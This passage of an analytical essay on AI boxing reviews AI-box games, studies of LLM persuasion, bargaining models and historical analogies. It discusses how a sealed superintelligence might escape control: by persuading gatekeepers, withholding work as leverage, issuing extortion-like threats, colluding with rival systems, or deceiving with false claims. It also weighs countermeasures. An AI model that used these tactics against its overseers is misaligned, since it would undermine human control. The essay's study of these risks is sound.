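The stakes in the game are low whether the gatekeeper opens the box or keeps it shut. She knows that there is no AI, so nobody dies when she refuses a cure for cancer. A real gatekeeper might believe that thousands of people were dying each day because she refused. Real stakes would strengthen her reasons both to keep the box shut and to open it, and we can't tell from the games which would matter more.

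A real gatekeeper would also have to hold out for much longer than the gatekeepers in the experiments. If she had a 1 percent chance of giving in each day, independent of the other days, she would have only about an 8 percent chance of holding out for 250 working days. But a real system might not get that many attempts. Shulman suggested that a system might not try at all if a failed attempt would be punished, since it would be risking a 99 percent chance of being switched off for a 1 percent chance of success.

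The gatekeepers were unusual people, too. Yudkowsky's policy in 2002 was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. That made sense as a way to answer them, but they also liked arguing about AI on mailing lists. Later gatekeepers offered money mostly because they were curious. Demand for games with Tuxedage was so high that the price rose to $300 a game, plus $450 if the AI got out. The gatekeeper datawitch was certain from the start that a real superintelligence could escape.

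The programmer Hal Finney (2002) wondered how committed even the first two gatekeepers had been. They said they were firm, but he asked what they imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in. Finney proposed that other people question the gatekeeper in public before the game and give her reasons to refuse, which he thought would make a release much more impressive. Yudkowsky liked the idea and promised to suggest it next time.

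Corwin's games partly avoid this problem, because he approached his gatekeepers himself instead of waiting for volunteers. The games also had no time limit. They would be better evidence than Yudkowsky's if there were a proper count and published transcripts.

### One gatekeeper or an institution

The rules give one person both the ability and the right to release the AI. Few prisons work like this. Plenty of prisoners presumably argue for their release, as a contributor to Byzantine Laser's thread observed, but very few get out by persuading a guard. Another guard checks the door, and a disloyal guard can lose his job. Psychologists often talk to prisoners, but they don't carry the keys.

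An AI company could copy this by giving control of the outside connections to people who never talk to the system. It could also require several people to agree before opening the box. If each of five gatekeepers independently had a 60 percent chance of giving in, all five would do so only about 8 percent of the time. If any one of them could open the box alone, the chance of a release would be about 99 percent. Their decisions wouldn't really be independent, though, since an argument that convinces one person may well convince a colleague, and the first person could then help to make the case.

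A waiting period might also help. SoundLogic, who released Tuxedage, no longer stood by the decision "after a fair bit of thought", and described it as more like a phase than a momentary lapse. A gatekeeper's week of reflection passes in one line of text in the game, whereas a gatekeeper at a company would have a real week to sleep and talk to other people. Yudkowsky suggested several versions with committees on his page but didn't have time to run them, and none of the games in the table used a committee.

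In June 2001, before the AI-box experiments, a member of the SL4 mailing list imagined spending thirty minutes in the box with a gun to use on the processor and no way to open the box. Carl Feynman replied that it is easy to keep a system in a box forever, but that a useful jail must also be able to release its prisoner. Someone outside therefore has to decide when to release the system, and that person will hear from everyone it has helped.

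Feynman told a story to show how an isolated superintelligence could gain influence through its visitors. The first visitor gets stock tips and becomes a billionaire. Another saves her marriage, and a third gets the formula for a pill that cures schizophrenia. The system is always very nice and never asks to leave. But the billionaire offers five billion dollars to have it run a mutual fund, and the pharmacologist wants to give it a laboratory to cure other illnesses. The followers of a spiritual teacher it has advised hold a peaceful vigil on the lawn. Even if the person in charge refuses them all, the board of directors might not, or the government, or an employee who has walked off with a backup tape.

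Feynman believed that a superintelligence could probably also control people's minds. He left this out of the story because some members of the list doubted it, and because the pressure to release the system was overwhelming without it.

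## How well do AI systems persuade people, and does greater ability help?

In 2001, some of Carl Feynman's readers doubted that a superintelligence could control people's minds, and nobody had measurements that could settle the question. Researchers have since measured how well existing AI systems persuade people, in experiments with well over 100,000 participants.

If the leverage position is right, more capable AI systems should be better at persuading people, and a superintelligence should be better still. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped start the deep learning boom, predicted in 2023 that an AI much smarter than people would be very good at manipulation because it would have learned that from us.

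Skeptics expect intelligence to help with persuasion only up to a point. Barak and Edelman compare persuasion to talking a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy, where a large advantage in intelligence soon stops helping. The journalist Timothy Lee gives another reason in Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*. He argues that people trust old friends and people like themselves, and find conversation in person more convincing than email, but an AI has no friends and can't meet anyone in person. Lee thinks it might trick some gullible people into sending money, but that it would need people willing to help it for months or years and keep this secret from their families.

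The comparison with the dog is weaker than it looks. An owner can't talk a dog into giving up a bone because the dog can't follow an argument, but a human gatekeeper can. The owner can also take the bone by hand or swap it for a piece of chicken. A sealed system can't physically take anything, though it might have something to offer in exchange.

### AI against champion debaters

The best test so far comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They analyzed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Most of the conversations were about ten British policy questions. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes without being told whether it was a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. An effect of 5 points means people ended up 5 points closer to the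 persuader's side than people who had chatted about something neutral.

To find good human persuaders, the researchers held a four-round tournament for 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against the AI systems. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the policies themselves and could win £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of the debaters came back for coaching, where they practiced against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

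| Persuader | Preparation | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers; a week's notice of the policies | 6.9 |
| Best players from the tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with the coaching tool | 9.7 |
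| AI held to the debaters' length and speed | Instructions to use facts | About 10 |
| AI with no such limits | Instructions to use facts | About 13 |

Skill clearly helps. The debaters changed opinions nearly twice as much as ordinary people did, and the AI systems changed them even more. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 275 people with the AI systems in the first two studies, and none of the people was reliably more persuasive than the AI average.

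But the AI systems led because they wrote more. They replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI systems write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The people guarding a sealed system could easily impose the same limits. If the system were no more persuasive than today's AI systems, each gatekeeper would then face something like a coached champion debater, who is still about twice as persuasive as an ordinary person. A superintelligence might choose its 54 words much better than existing systems do, but we can't tell from this experiment how much better.

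The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. A gatekeeper who was persuaded but had to wait several months before acting would often have changed her mind back by then, unless the system could keep talking to her.

These results also bear on Lee's argument. The AI systems changed opinions more than human experts did, although they were strangers without bodies, so friendship and physical presence aren't necessary to change opinions. But the human persuaders were also strangers, and they had to type. Canvassers normally work face to face and might have done much better in person.

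Other comparisons have had mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between AI and human persuaders in earlier studies, which included models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared newer models with real campaign videos. Conversations with AI raised support for an immigration policy by about 20 percentage points, while a video raised it by 13.5. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the video lasted a minute at most and the AI wrote about 600 words and could answer objections.

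### Bigger models and the ceiling

The main evidence for a ceiling comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*. They had 24 models write short political messages and showed them to Americans in an experiment with 25,982 people. The models differed greatly in size, which the researchers measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For a model with N parameters, their estimate of the average effect in points was roughly

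effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(N / 37.9 billion).

Each tenfold increase in model size therefore adds about 2.9 points (1.26 × ln(10)). Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters adds as much as going from 70 billion to 700 billion.

A curve like this keeps getting flatter but never reaches a maximum, so the argument for a real ceiling depends on why the larger models did better. Small models often wrote incoherently, went off topic or failed to argue for the assigned side. Once the researchers adjusted for these failures, size no longer made a detectable difference. The best models already had perfect scores for staying coherent and on topic, so they could not improve further on either.

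This ceiling was partly due to the format. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults, mostly in conversations. GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word message. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

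In these conversations, training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.59 points. If that trend continued, a model trained with a million times as much would gain about 9.5 points (6 × 1.59). It would be noticeably more persuasive than today's systems, but people would still disagree with it quite often.

I wouldn't trust this line for a superintelligence, though, because size is a poor measure of ability. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundred times the computing power. General ability doesn't predict persuasion very well either. xAI reported that its Grok 4 scored about twice as high as OpenAI's earlier o3 on a difficult exam covering many subjects, but Chen and colleagues found Grok 4 the least persuasive of the four models in their second experiment. Its average effect was about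 12 percentage points, compared with about 19 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

These experiments also don't show what would happen if a system planned its persuasion around a particular person's mind. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), o3 couldn't persuade a perfectly rational bot when it had to work out what the bot knew and wanted. But it persuaded human targets more than half the time, though it barely tried to learn what they knew and wanted. Existing systems can apparently persuade people without much insight into them. A superintelligence could have that insight, and nobody knows how much more persuasive it would make the system.

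### Training, facts and personal data

The 2025 experiments separated several possible sources of persuasive power. A sealed system would have some of them but not others.

| Source of persuasive power | Measured gain | What a sealed system would have |
|---|---|---|
| Larger scale | 1.59 points for ten times the computing power | All of it |
| Training for persuasion | 2.3 points for open models, 0.6 for commercial ones | Whatever its makers gave it, and few new conversations to learn from |
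| Instructions to argue with facts | 2.3 points | As many facts as its channel can carry |
| Personal data | 0.4 points | What gatekeepers reveal, and anything about them in its training data |

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. A persuading system then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method made a small model that could run on a laptop about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

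A sealed system would find it hard to collect that much data. If five gatekeepers each had one conversation with it every working day, they would produce about 1,250 conversations a year, so it would need about 45 years to collect 56,283. It would also have to find out whether each conversation had changed anyone's mind. It could learn from other people's records if somebody supplied them, which is one reason the UK AI Security Institute doesn't share transcripts labelled with how much each person's views changed.

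Facts seem to matter more than well-chosen emotional or moral appeals. In 2024 Costello and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo argue with people, over three turns, about conspiracy theories those people believed. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of the field, calls the effect large and durable but notes that no humans tried the same task for comparison. In the 2025 experiments, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

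The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to argue with facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the contest with the debaters, people were barely more likely to suspect a persuader of making things up when more of the claims were wrong. A gatekeeper who checked every claim would be better protected, but she couldn't do this during a live conversation, because there would be too many to check. The AI in the contest made about 37 claims per conversation.

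This result may not hold generally. When Chen and colleagues gave their models the same kind of instruction to use facts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 became somewhat more persuasive, but GPT-5's effect fell from about 20 percentage points to 11. Citing sources and numbers had no clear link with persuasion in their conversations. Suggesting a specific action, such as signing a petition, had the strongest link. Using many facts is probably one good way for an AI to persuade people, but not the only one.

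A persuader who relies on volume also depends on how much the other person will read. An unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation with the debaters' audience. Ten times as many would take over an hour to read at an ordinary speed. Most people would stop before the end, but a gatekeeper's job might require her to read all of it.

Many people worry most about AI using personal data to persuade, but the evidence that such data helps has weakened. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran debates with 900 people. When GPT-4 had its opponent's personal details, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were 81 percent higher than in debates between two humans. Without the details, it had no significant advantage over a human. But in an *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues reported a calculation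 error and said the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal details could be due to chance (P = 0.07). In the much larger 2025 experiments, personal data added only 0.43 points on average and never more than one point.

But those experiments gave the AI only a short profile of each person or a few sentences about their views. A system that had talked to the same gatekeeper every day for two years would know far more about her, including which of its earlier arguments had persuaded her.

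### From changing an opinion to breaking a rule

Shifting someone's opinion by 13 points on a 100-point scale falls far short of persuading her to let an isolated AI out. A gatekeeper who rated her agreement with "we should release the system" at 10 would still be firmly against it after a 13-point increase to 23. She also risks nothing by changing a survey answer, but if she broke the rules to release the system, she could lose her job, go to prison or cause a disaster.

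AI systems can persuade people to act when the action takes little effort or money. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. In a contest between an AI and professional canvassers, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

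Changing people's opinions and changing their behavior turned out to be different skills. The conversations that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most petition signatures, and arguing with facts about the issue was the least effective of eight ways to get someone to sign. Signing rose most among people who already supported the petition, though their opinions changed less than other people's. The most vulnerable gatekeeper may therefore be one who already half wants to let the AI out.

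*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which being misled cost people a small amount of money. They answered ten quiz questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for correct ones. A persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 59.9 percent for the human persuaders.

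When Claude argued for the wrong answer, people got 55 percent of the questions right, compared with 70 percent for people who worked alone. They didn't know that listening to Claude was losing them money. A gatekeeper could harm herself in the same way if the system convinced her that a dangerous step was safe. Convincing her of that is easier than getting her to knowingly break a rule.

Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank, from about 13 points at the start, by about one point with each question, mainly on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. People who remained confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice much less often afterwards. A sealed system that deceived its gatekeeper would risk losing her trust in the same way, so it would have good reason to lie only about something important.

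None of these experiments asked anyone to knowingly break a rule or risk a job, and an ethics board would have good reasons to refuse one that did. The nearest well-known evidence comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, which tested obedience to a human. Nearly two-thirds of people gave what they thought were dangerous electric shocks when an experimenter in the room told them to continue. When he gave his orders by telephone, only about a fifth obeyed to the end. This supports Lee's view that presence matters, but it also shows that some people obeyed even when the experimenter was not in the room.

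A calculation shows why a large effect on opinions may lead few people to break a rule. Suppose willingness to open the box follows a bell curve, and the average gatekeeper is 3 standard deviations short of opening it. About one in 740 would open it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment in which one openly persuasive conversation moved opinions about a government policy by 0.36 standard deviations. If a conversation moved every gatekeeper's willingness by that much, about one in 240 would open the box, which is three times as many but still very few. If the average gatekeeper were already at the point of opening it, the same conversation would raise the share from 50 percent to 64 percent.

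The calculation assumes that people's willingness to help is as easy to change as their opinions, and the petition experiments are a reason to doubt that. The result also depends heavily on how willing the gatekeepers are to begin with, so an employer could gain more by choosing them carefully than by making the system slightly less persuasive.

### Five gatekeepers or a million readers

Suppose a system has a one in 1,000 chance of persuading any given person to do something seriously harmful on its behalf. With five gatekeepers, the chance that at least one gives in is 1 − 0.999^5, or about 0.5 percent. With an audience of a million, about 1,000 people would give in, almost certainly between 900 and 1,100.

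Now suppose the system becomes ten times as persuasive and succeeds with one person in 100. The chance that at least one of the five gatekeepers gives in is still only about 5 percent. Reaching a million readers instead of five gatekeepers raises the expected number of people who give in by a factor of 200,000, and no plausible improvement in persuasion could do as much with an audience of five. Isolation therefore limits persuasion mainly by limiting the audience. It also lets the owner choose the audience, whereas a million readers will include people who are lonely, desperate or very angry with the owner.

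The thousand people in the large audience can't release the AI, so persuading one of them is less useful to it than persuading a gatekeeper. But they could run its code, send it money or order materials for it, and some of them might work for the company that owns it.

A large audience may not pay much attention, however. Velez and colleagues gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some of them had a version secretly instructed to argue against their opinion on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Their opinions moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much as after the single open conversation.

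The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade people about basic income. It brought up the subject in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to encourage mentions. When basic income did come up, the discussion of it was typically about 54 words long, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People still rated the secretly persuasive chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

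The secret campaign moved about 1 percent of people to the chatbot's side on a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, though that estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If the effect is real, it would move 10,000 people in an audience of a million, which could decide a close election, but an average of only 0.05 people in a group of five gatekeepers.

An isolated system can talk to very few people, but unlike these users, its gatekeepers have to read its output because that is their job. Their experience would be closer to the open conversations, where the researchers chose the subject and paid people to discuss it.

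Gatekeepers would also get to know the system. During the first four weeks, before any secret persuasion began, people's average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The secret persuasion later had a somewhat larger effect on people who trusted the chatbot, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Lee points out that people trust longtime friends more than strangers. That would begin to favor the system if a gatekeeper had talked to it every day for five years and it had never let her down.

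## What could it gain by offering something in return?

A sealed system wouldn't need to change a gatekeeper's mind if it had something she already wanted. Suppose it has given her designs for two good cancer drugs. It could tell her truthfully that it has a third, and ask for twice as much computing time before handing it over. She might agree because she wants the drug, even if she still thinks giving the system more computing time is a bad idea.

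The system can bargain like this only if it has aims of its own and can hold back its work. If it always answered as well as it could, people would get the third drug whether or not they gave it anything.

### Power as the other side's dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) argued that power is a property of the relation between two parties, not of a person. In his account, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants what A supplies, and falls as it becomes easier for B to get the same thing elsewhere.

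Emerson gives the example of two children who have only each other to play with, and who take turns. Then a third child moves into the neighborhood and befriends the first but not the second. The first child now has someone else to play with and slowly comes to dominate the second, despite being no stronger or cleverer than before.

By this rule, intelligence gives a system power only if the system can use it to supply something that people want and can't easily get from anyone else. A mind that was brilliant only at a game nobody played would have no power of this kind. Emerson thought people value physicists above plumbers mainly because physicists are harder to replace, rather than because they contribute more. A superintelligence would do well by this standard, since no person could replace it.

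The rule also gives people a great deal of power over the system, because it depends on them for electricity, hardware and news and can't get these elsewhere while it is isolated. But Emerson denied that power in one direction cancels power in the other. Two people who depend heavily on each other can each get the other to do things that a casual friend never could. The owner of a superintelligence could therefore be able to switch it off and still make large concessions to it.

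In Emerson's theory, the weaker side can restore the balance in four ways. A hospital that relied on an oracle for drug doses could do without some treatments, or keep enough pharmacists to manage without it. It could give the oracle a greater stake in something that only the hospital provides. It could also join with other hospitals, so that the oracle had to deal with them as a group.

Emerson also describes how the weaker side can revise its values until giving in no longer hurts, which makes the imbalance easier to bear but doesn't reduce it. If the hospital came to see the oracle's requests as a routine part of its operations, it would still be just as vulnerable to the next one.

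### Dividing the gains

In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) worked out how two rational people would divide the gains from cooperating. Each has a fallback, which is what they get without a deal. Nash's solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two people's gains over their fallbacks. If they can pay each other in money or something similar, each gets their fallback plus half of what cooperation adds.

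Suppose cooperation between people and a sealed superintelligence is worth 100. Without a deal, the system gets 0 and people get 40 from the work of their own scientists, so cooperation adds 60. If the system gets x of that 60, the product of the gains is x(60 − x), which is largest when x is 30. At that split, people end up with 70 and the system gets concessions worth 30.

Now suppose people come to rely on the system. They close laboratories and stop training scientists, until losing it would leave them with −60 instead of 40. Cooperation still produces 100, so it now adds 160. The system gets half of that, 80, and people get −60 + 80, or 20. The system is no more intelligent than before, but people depend on it far more.

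People would be right to accept this deal, since refusing would leave them at −60. But they had 40 before they began to rely on the system. Mohseni (2026) argues more generally in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, which can be less than it had before the two sides met. In Mohseni's model, people would have less after failed talks because they would lose some of what they own in the failed negotiation, while in this example they would have less because they have forgotten how to manage alone.

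This could happen without anyone planning it, as in the hospital whose younger doctors never learned to set difficult doses. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) points out that pilots who rely heavily on autopilot can lose some of their flying skill.

Nash assumed that both sides bargain equally well, which seems unlikely here. If the superintelligence were skillful enough to take 90 percent of the gain, it would get 54 in the first case instead of 30. It could never get more than 60, because beyond that people would do better on their own. In the second case, it would get 144 with the same skill, which is more than the cooperation produces. People would have to make up the difference from what they already owned, and would still prefer this to losing the system. Bargaining skill is therefore worth much more to a system that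 people can't do without.

The figure of 40 also comes with a caveat. *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics* (Wickelgren, 2004) gives the example of a woman selling her house. She can live in it while she negotiates, so its comfort strengthens her position throughout. But she can accept a second buyer's offer only by ending her talks with the first, so that offer affects the price only if it is higher than what the first buyer would have paid anyway.

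If people's own scientists keep working during the talks, as the example assumes, the system gets 30. But suppose the 40 comes from a contract that people can sign only if they give up on the system for good, and they get nothing during the talks. An equal split would already give them 50, so they gain nothing by threatening to leave for 40, and the system gets 50 too. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested this rule and found that it predicted the deals well compared with the usual method, which treats every alternative as a fallback. According to Wickelgren, the bargainers were students at the London School of Economics who had never studied bargaining theory.

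### Broken promises, restarts and rivals

Someone who holds the sealed-can position could reply that people don't have to bargain fairly with a machine in a box. They could promise it concessions worth 30, take the drug design and give it nothing, and it couldn't sue them.

A system that doubted people would keep their promises would ask for more. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, an essay about trading with AI systems that secretly have aims of their own, says that people would have to offer better terms to make up for this risk. If the system thinks it has an even chance of getting what they promise, a promise of 60 is worth only 30 to it.

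It would have good reasons to doubt an offer from people. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* notes that people routinely lie to AI systems in safety tests. A real offer could therefore look like another test. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* adds that people control much of what an AI sees and remembers. Forethought discusses a proposal by Lukas Finnveden that companies publish the circumstances in which they intend to be honest with their systems. This would help only if the systems believed the companies meant it.

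The system could also protect itself by trading in small steps. It could hand over a tenth of a design, wait for a tenth of the extra computing time, and stop if nothing came. This works for rewards it can notice while sealed, but wouldn't for a promise to release it in ten years.

People also have an advantage in negotiating because they can restart the system from a saved copy that doesn't remember earlier attempts. They could repeat the negotiation many times, offering a little less each time, to learn the least it would accept. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* points out that this makes negotiating riskier for the AI, since people may learn its secrets while it forgets the conversation.

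This could save people a lot, but a restart brings back the same system. If one copy refuses every offer below 30, the next probably will too. Even a hundred copies running side by side wouldn't compete with each other if they all wanted the same thing. A system that knew about restarts could also decide to refuse low offers every time, so that people had nothing to gain by trying again.

Other systems that really competed with it would weaken its position much more. If people could leave for a rival's offer worth 90, this system would have to match it and could keep only 10. Mohseni proves that if an AI can buy the same thing from any of several identical groups of people, each group gets only its fallback. The same reasoning applies when the AI systems are the suppliers. Competition is the best of the sealed-can replies because it works even if people want the answers very badly. It would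 have less effect if the companies that owned the systems were also competing to offer them better terms.

But rivals limit what a system can demand only if they are nearly as good as it is and compete with it. Trivedi and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to charge more than a competitive price without explicitly communicating. Sealed systems might likewise hold out for more if each worked out that undercutting the others would leave all of them with nothing.

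*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes a more deliberate method. Researchers at MIRI, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wrote programs that could read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. One, FairBot, cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if written in different programming languages.

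Owners could make this difficult by never showing one system another's code. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* suggests varying the training data between generations, so that successive systems are less likely to share aims. Neither measure would stop two systems from correctly guessing each other's reasoning.

### Promises that people can't enforce

People have the opposite problem when the system makes the promise. If Anyone Builds It compares them to someone buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the salesman wants $8,000. The purchase makes sense only if the car has more than an 80 percent chance of working. But the salesman is smarter than the buyer, and if he sees that the buyer can't tell a working car from a broken one, he brings out a broken one.

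If a superintelligence promised to behave well after its release, people couldn't read its mind well enough to know whether it would keep its word, and they couldn't punish it if it didn't. Mohseni describes the same difficulty without assuming dishonesty. A side that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep to today's terms, because it will be able to demand better ones.

People can enforce much more of a deal while the system is sealed, since they can test a drug before giving anything in return and can switch the system off if it cheats. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* similarly distinguishes things that people can check at once from things that they can check only later, which are worth less to them if they don't trust the AI. The essay also points out that the negotiators may not have the authority to offer what the AI wants. A gatekeeper could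 perhaps offer more computing time, but the system would know that she couldn't offer a share of the world's resources.

A sealed system is therefore well placed to trade finished work for small concessions, but it would struggle to win its freedom with promises. It could instead deliver a cure first and ask for release afterwards. Once people had the cure, though, they would have less reason to let the system out.

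Trade would be easier if both sides could make credible commitments, meaning ones that others believe they will carry out. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that the same ability makes extortion easier. If a hospital's oracle could convince everyone that it would stop setting doses on Friday unless it got a network connection, the hospital would have to take the threat seriously.

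### When a stronger party would pay

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson asks when a superintelligence would trade with people even though it could rob them. The system in his model gives no weight to human welfare and wants as many resources as it can get. In his running example, it wants zinc, which people own and produce. He begins with a system that governments can still punish, then makes people's position progressively worse.

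| People's position | What the superintelligence does | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Their government can punish theft | Buys the zinc | Punishing theft costs people less than putting up with it |
| They can't punish it, but can move to a rival superintelligence's territory | Takes some of the zinc | It is patient |
| They can't punish it or leave | Taxes them, leaving enough to keep them working | It is patient |
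| It has only one chance to take anything from them | Pays in advance for zinc they haven't made yet | It is patient enough to wait for delivery |

A superintelligence gains more by taxing people than by plundering them if it is patient enough. Suppose it can either tax them 40 units of zinc every year, or take 100 this year and only 10 a year afterward, because people become discouraged and produce less. If it values next year's zinc at a fraction d of this year's, taxing is better when d is at least (100 − 40)/(100 − 10), or about 0.67. Thompson expects a superintelligence to meet such thresholds easily because it has no natural lifespan, so most of its existence lies in the future.

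Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the system, they can't leave, and the system is impatient. This is a useful reminder that a much stronger party doesn't always take everything, but avoiding the worst outcome is a low standard. In the two middle cases the system never pays for anything, and Thompson accepts that it might enslave people, as a "rational slave-owner" that kept them healthy so that they worked better. The conclusion that the system would tax people also depends on them producing something that it can't get more easily without them.

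Every system in Thompson's model can steal, so none of them is sealed, and he doesn't consider how sealing one would reverse the roles. People could then copy any finished design from the computer without giving anything in return, but they couldn't take a design that the system hadn't produced yet. Like the people in Thompson's last case, the system could do the minimum until somebody gave it something in advance.

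Whether people would trade with the system depends on what they could get by ignoring it. If they could get benefits worth 60 by ignoring it and 80 by trading, they would do their part first as long as they valued a later delivery at least three-quarters as much as an immediate one. They would also be safer than most people who go first in a trade, since they could switch the system off if it delivered nothing.

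### Captive engineers

Human captives have sometimes been in a similar position. In October 1937 the Soviet secret police arrested Andrei Tupolev, the country's leading aircraft designer, and later put him to work in a prison design bureau. He listed other arrested specialists he needed, and the police brought many of them from prisons and labor camps. Sergei Korolev, a rocket engineer who had nearly died at a gold mine in the Far East, joined the bureau in 1940.

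The prisoners designed the Tu-2, which first flew in January 1941 and became one of the best Soviet bombers of the Second World War. The state released Tupolev that summer and Korolev in 1944. Korolev later led the work that put the first satellite and the first human into orbit.

The imprisoned designers gained something from being useful. They ate far better than prisoners in the camps, Tupolev got colleagues out of places where they might have died, and most of the designers eventually went free. The state depended on them heavily, partly because it had locked up so many of its other designers, but it decided on each of these concessions and never gave them any say over the police or the war.

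The bargaining example helps explain why. A captive engineer who refused to work went back to the camp, which might count as −100 if going home counts as 0. If the state's fallback is 40 and cooperation adds 160, an even split of the gain leaves the engineer with −20 and the state with 120. Although his work is extremely valuable, he accepts a deal that is worse than being left alone. A superintelligence that dreaded deletion would be in much the same position, but one that didn't mind being deleted would be far harder to threaten.

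The engineers also wanted the Soviet Union to win the war, and probably didn't want to govern it. Their case is good evidence that a state can get brilliant work out of captives without losing control of them, but weaker evidence about a captive that has very different aims and is much better at politics than its guards.

### Servants who became kings

The mayors of the palace began as managers of the royal household in the Frankish kingdoms, in what is now France and western Germany. During the seventh century, when several of the kings were children, the mayors began to command armies and hand out land and offices. When the king died in 737, the mayor Charles Martel left the throne empty and ruled until his own death four years later. His sons put another king on the throne in 743. In 751 one of them, Pippin, sent that king to a monastery and took the throne himself.

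Einhard, the biographer of Pippin's son Charlemagne, describes the last kings of the old dynasty as men with long hair and an empty title, who gave ambassadors the answers the mayor had taught them. Einhard served the family that had replaced them, so he had good reason to exaggerate. But few historians doubt that the mayors held most of the real power well before 751.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to what the leverage position predicts. The kings weren't conquered by an outsider, and for several generations they found it convenient to let a capable servant handle one more task. But by the end, the mayors had estates and soldiers of their own, so they resemble a system whose owners have opened one channel after another more than one that is still isolated. Even then, Pippin didn't rely on force alone and sought the pope's approval before he took the crown.

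### Lenin's train

In early 1917 Vladimir Lenin was living in Zurich, cut off from the revolution in Russia by the countries at war around Switzerland. He could still send text, and he wrote a series of *Letters from Afar* for his party's newspaper, but its editors in Petrograd printed only the first of them that spring, with large cuts.

The German government arranged for Lenin to cross Germany by train, in a carriage that it agreed to treat almost as foreign territory. It did so knowing that he wanted a revolution, because it hoped a revolution would take Russia out of the war. He reached Petrograd in April. His party's committee there at first voted heavily against his program, but within a month he had won over most of the party, and in November the party seized power.

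Germany got what it wanted in March 1918, when Lenin's government signed a peace treaty that gave up an enormous amount of territory. By November Germany had lost the war and was having a revolution of its own, and Lenin's government canceled the treaty. The German leaders had correctly predicted that Lenin would make peace, but they had no control over what he did afterward.

The owner of a sealed superintelligence could make the same choice and knowingly give it access because their aims agreed for the moment. But Lenin's case also supports the sealed-can position. While he could only write, even his own newspaper ignored most of his advice. He also had a party waiting for him in Petrograd, which a system that had always been in a box might not have.

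### The cases that people remember

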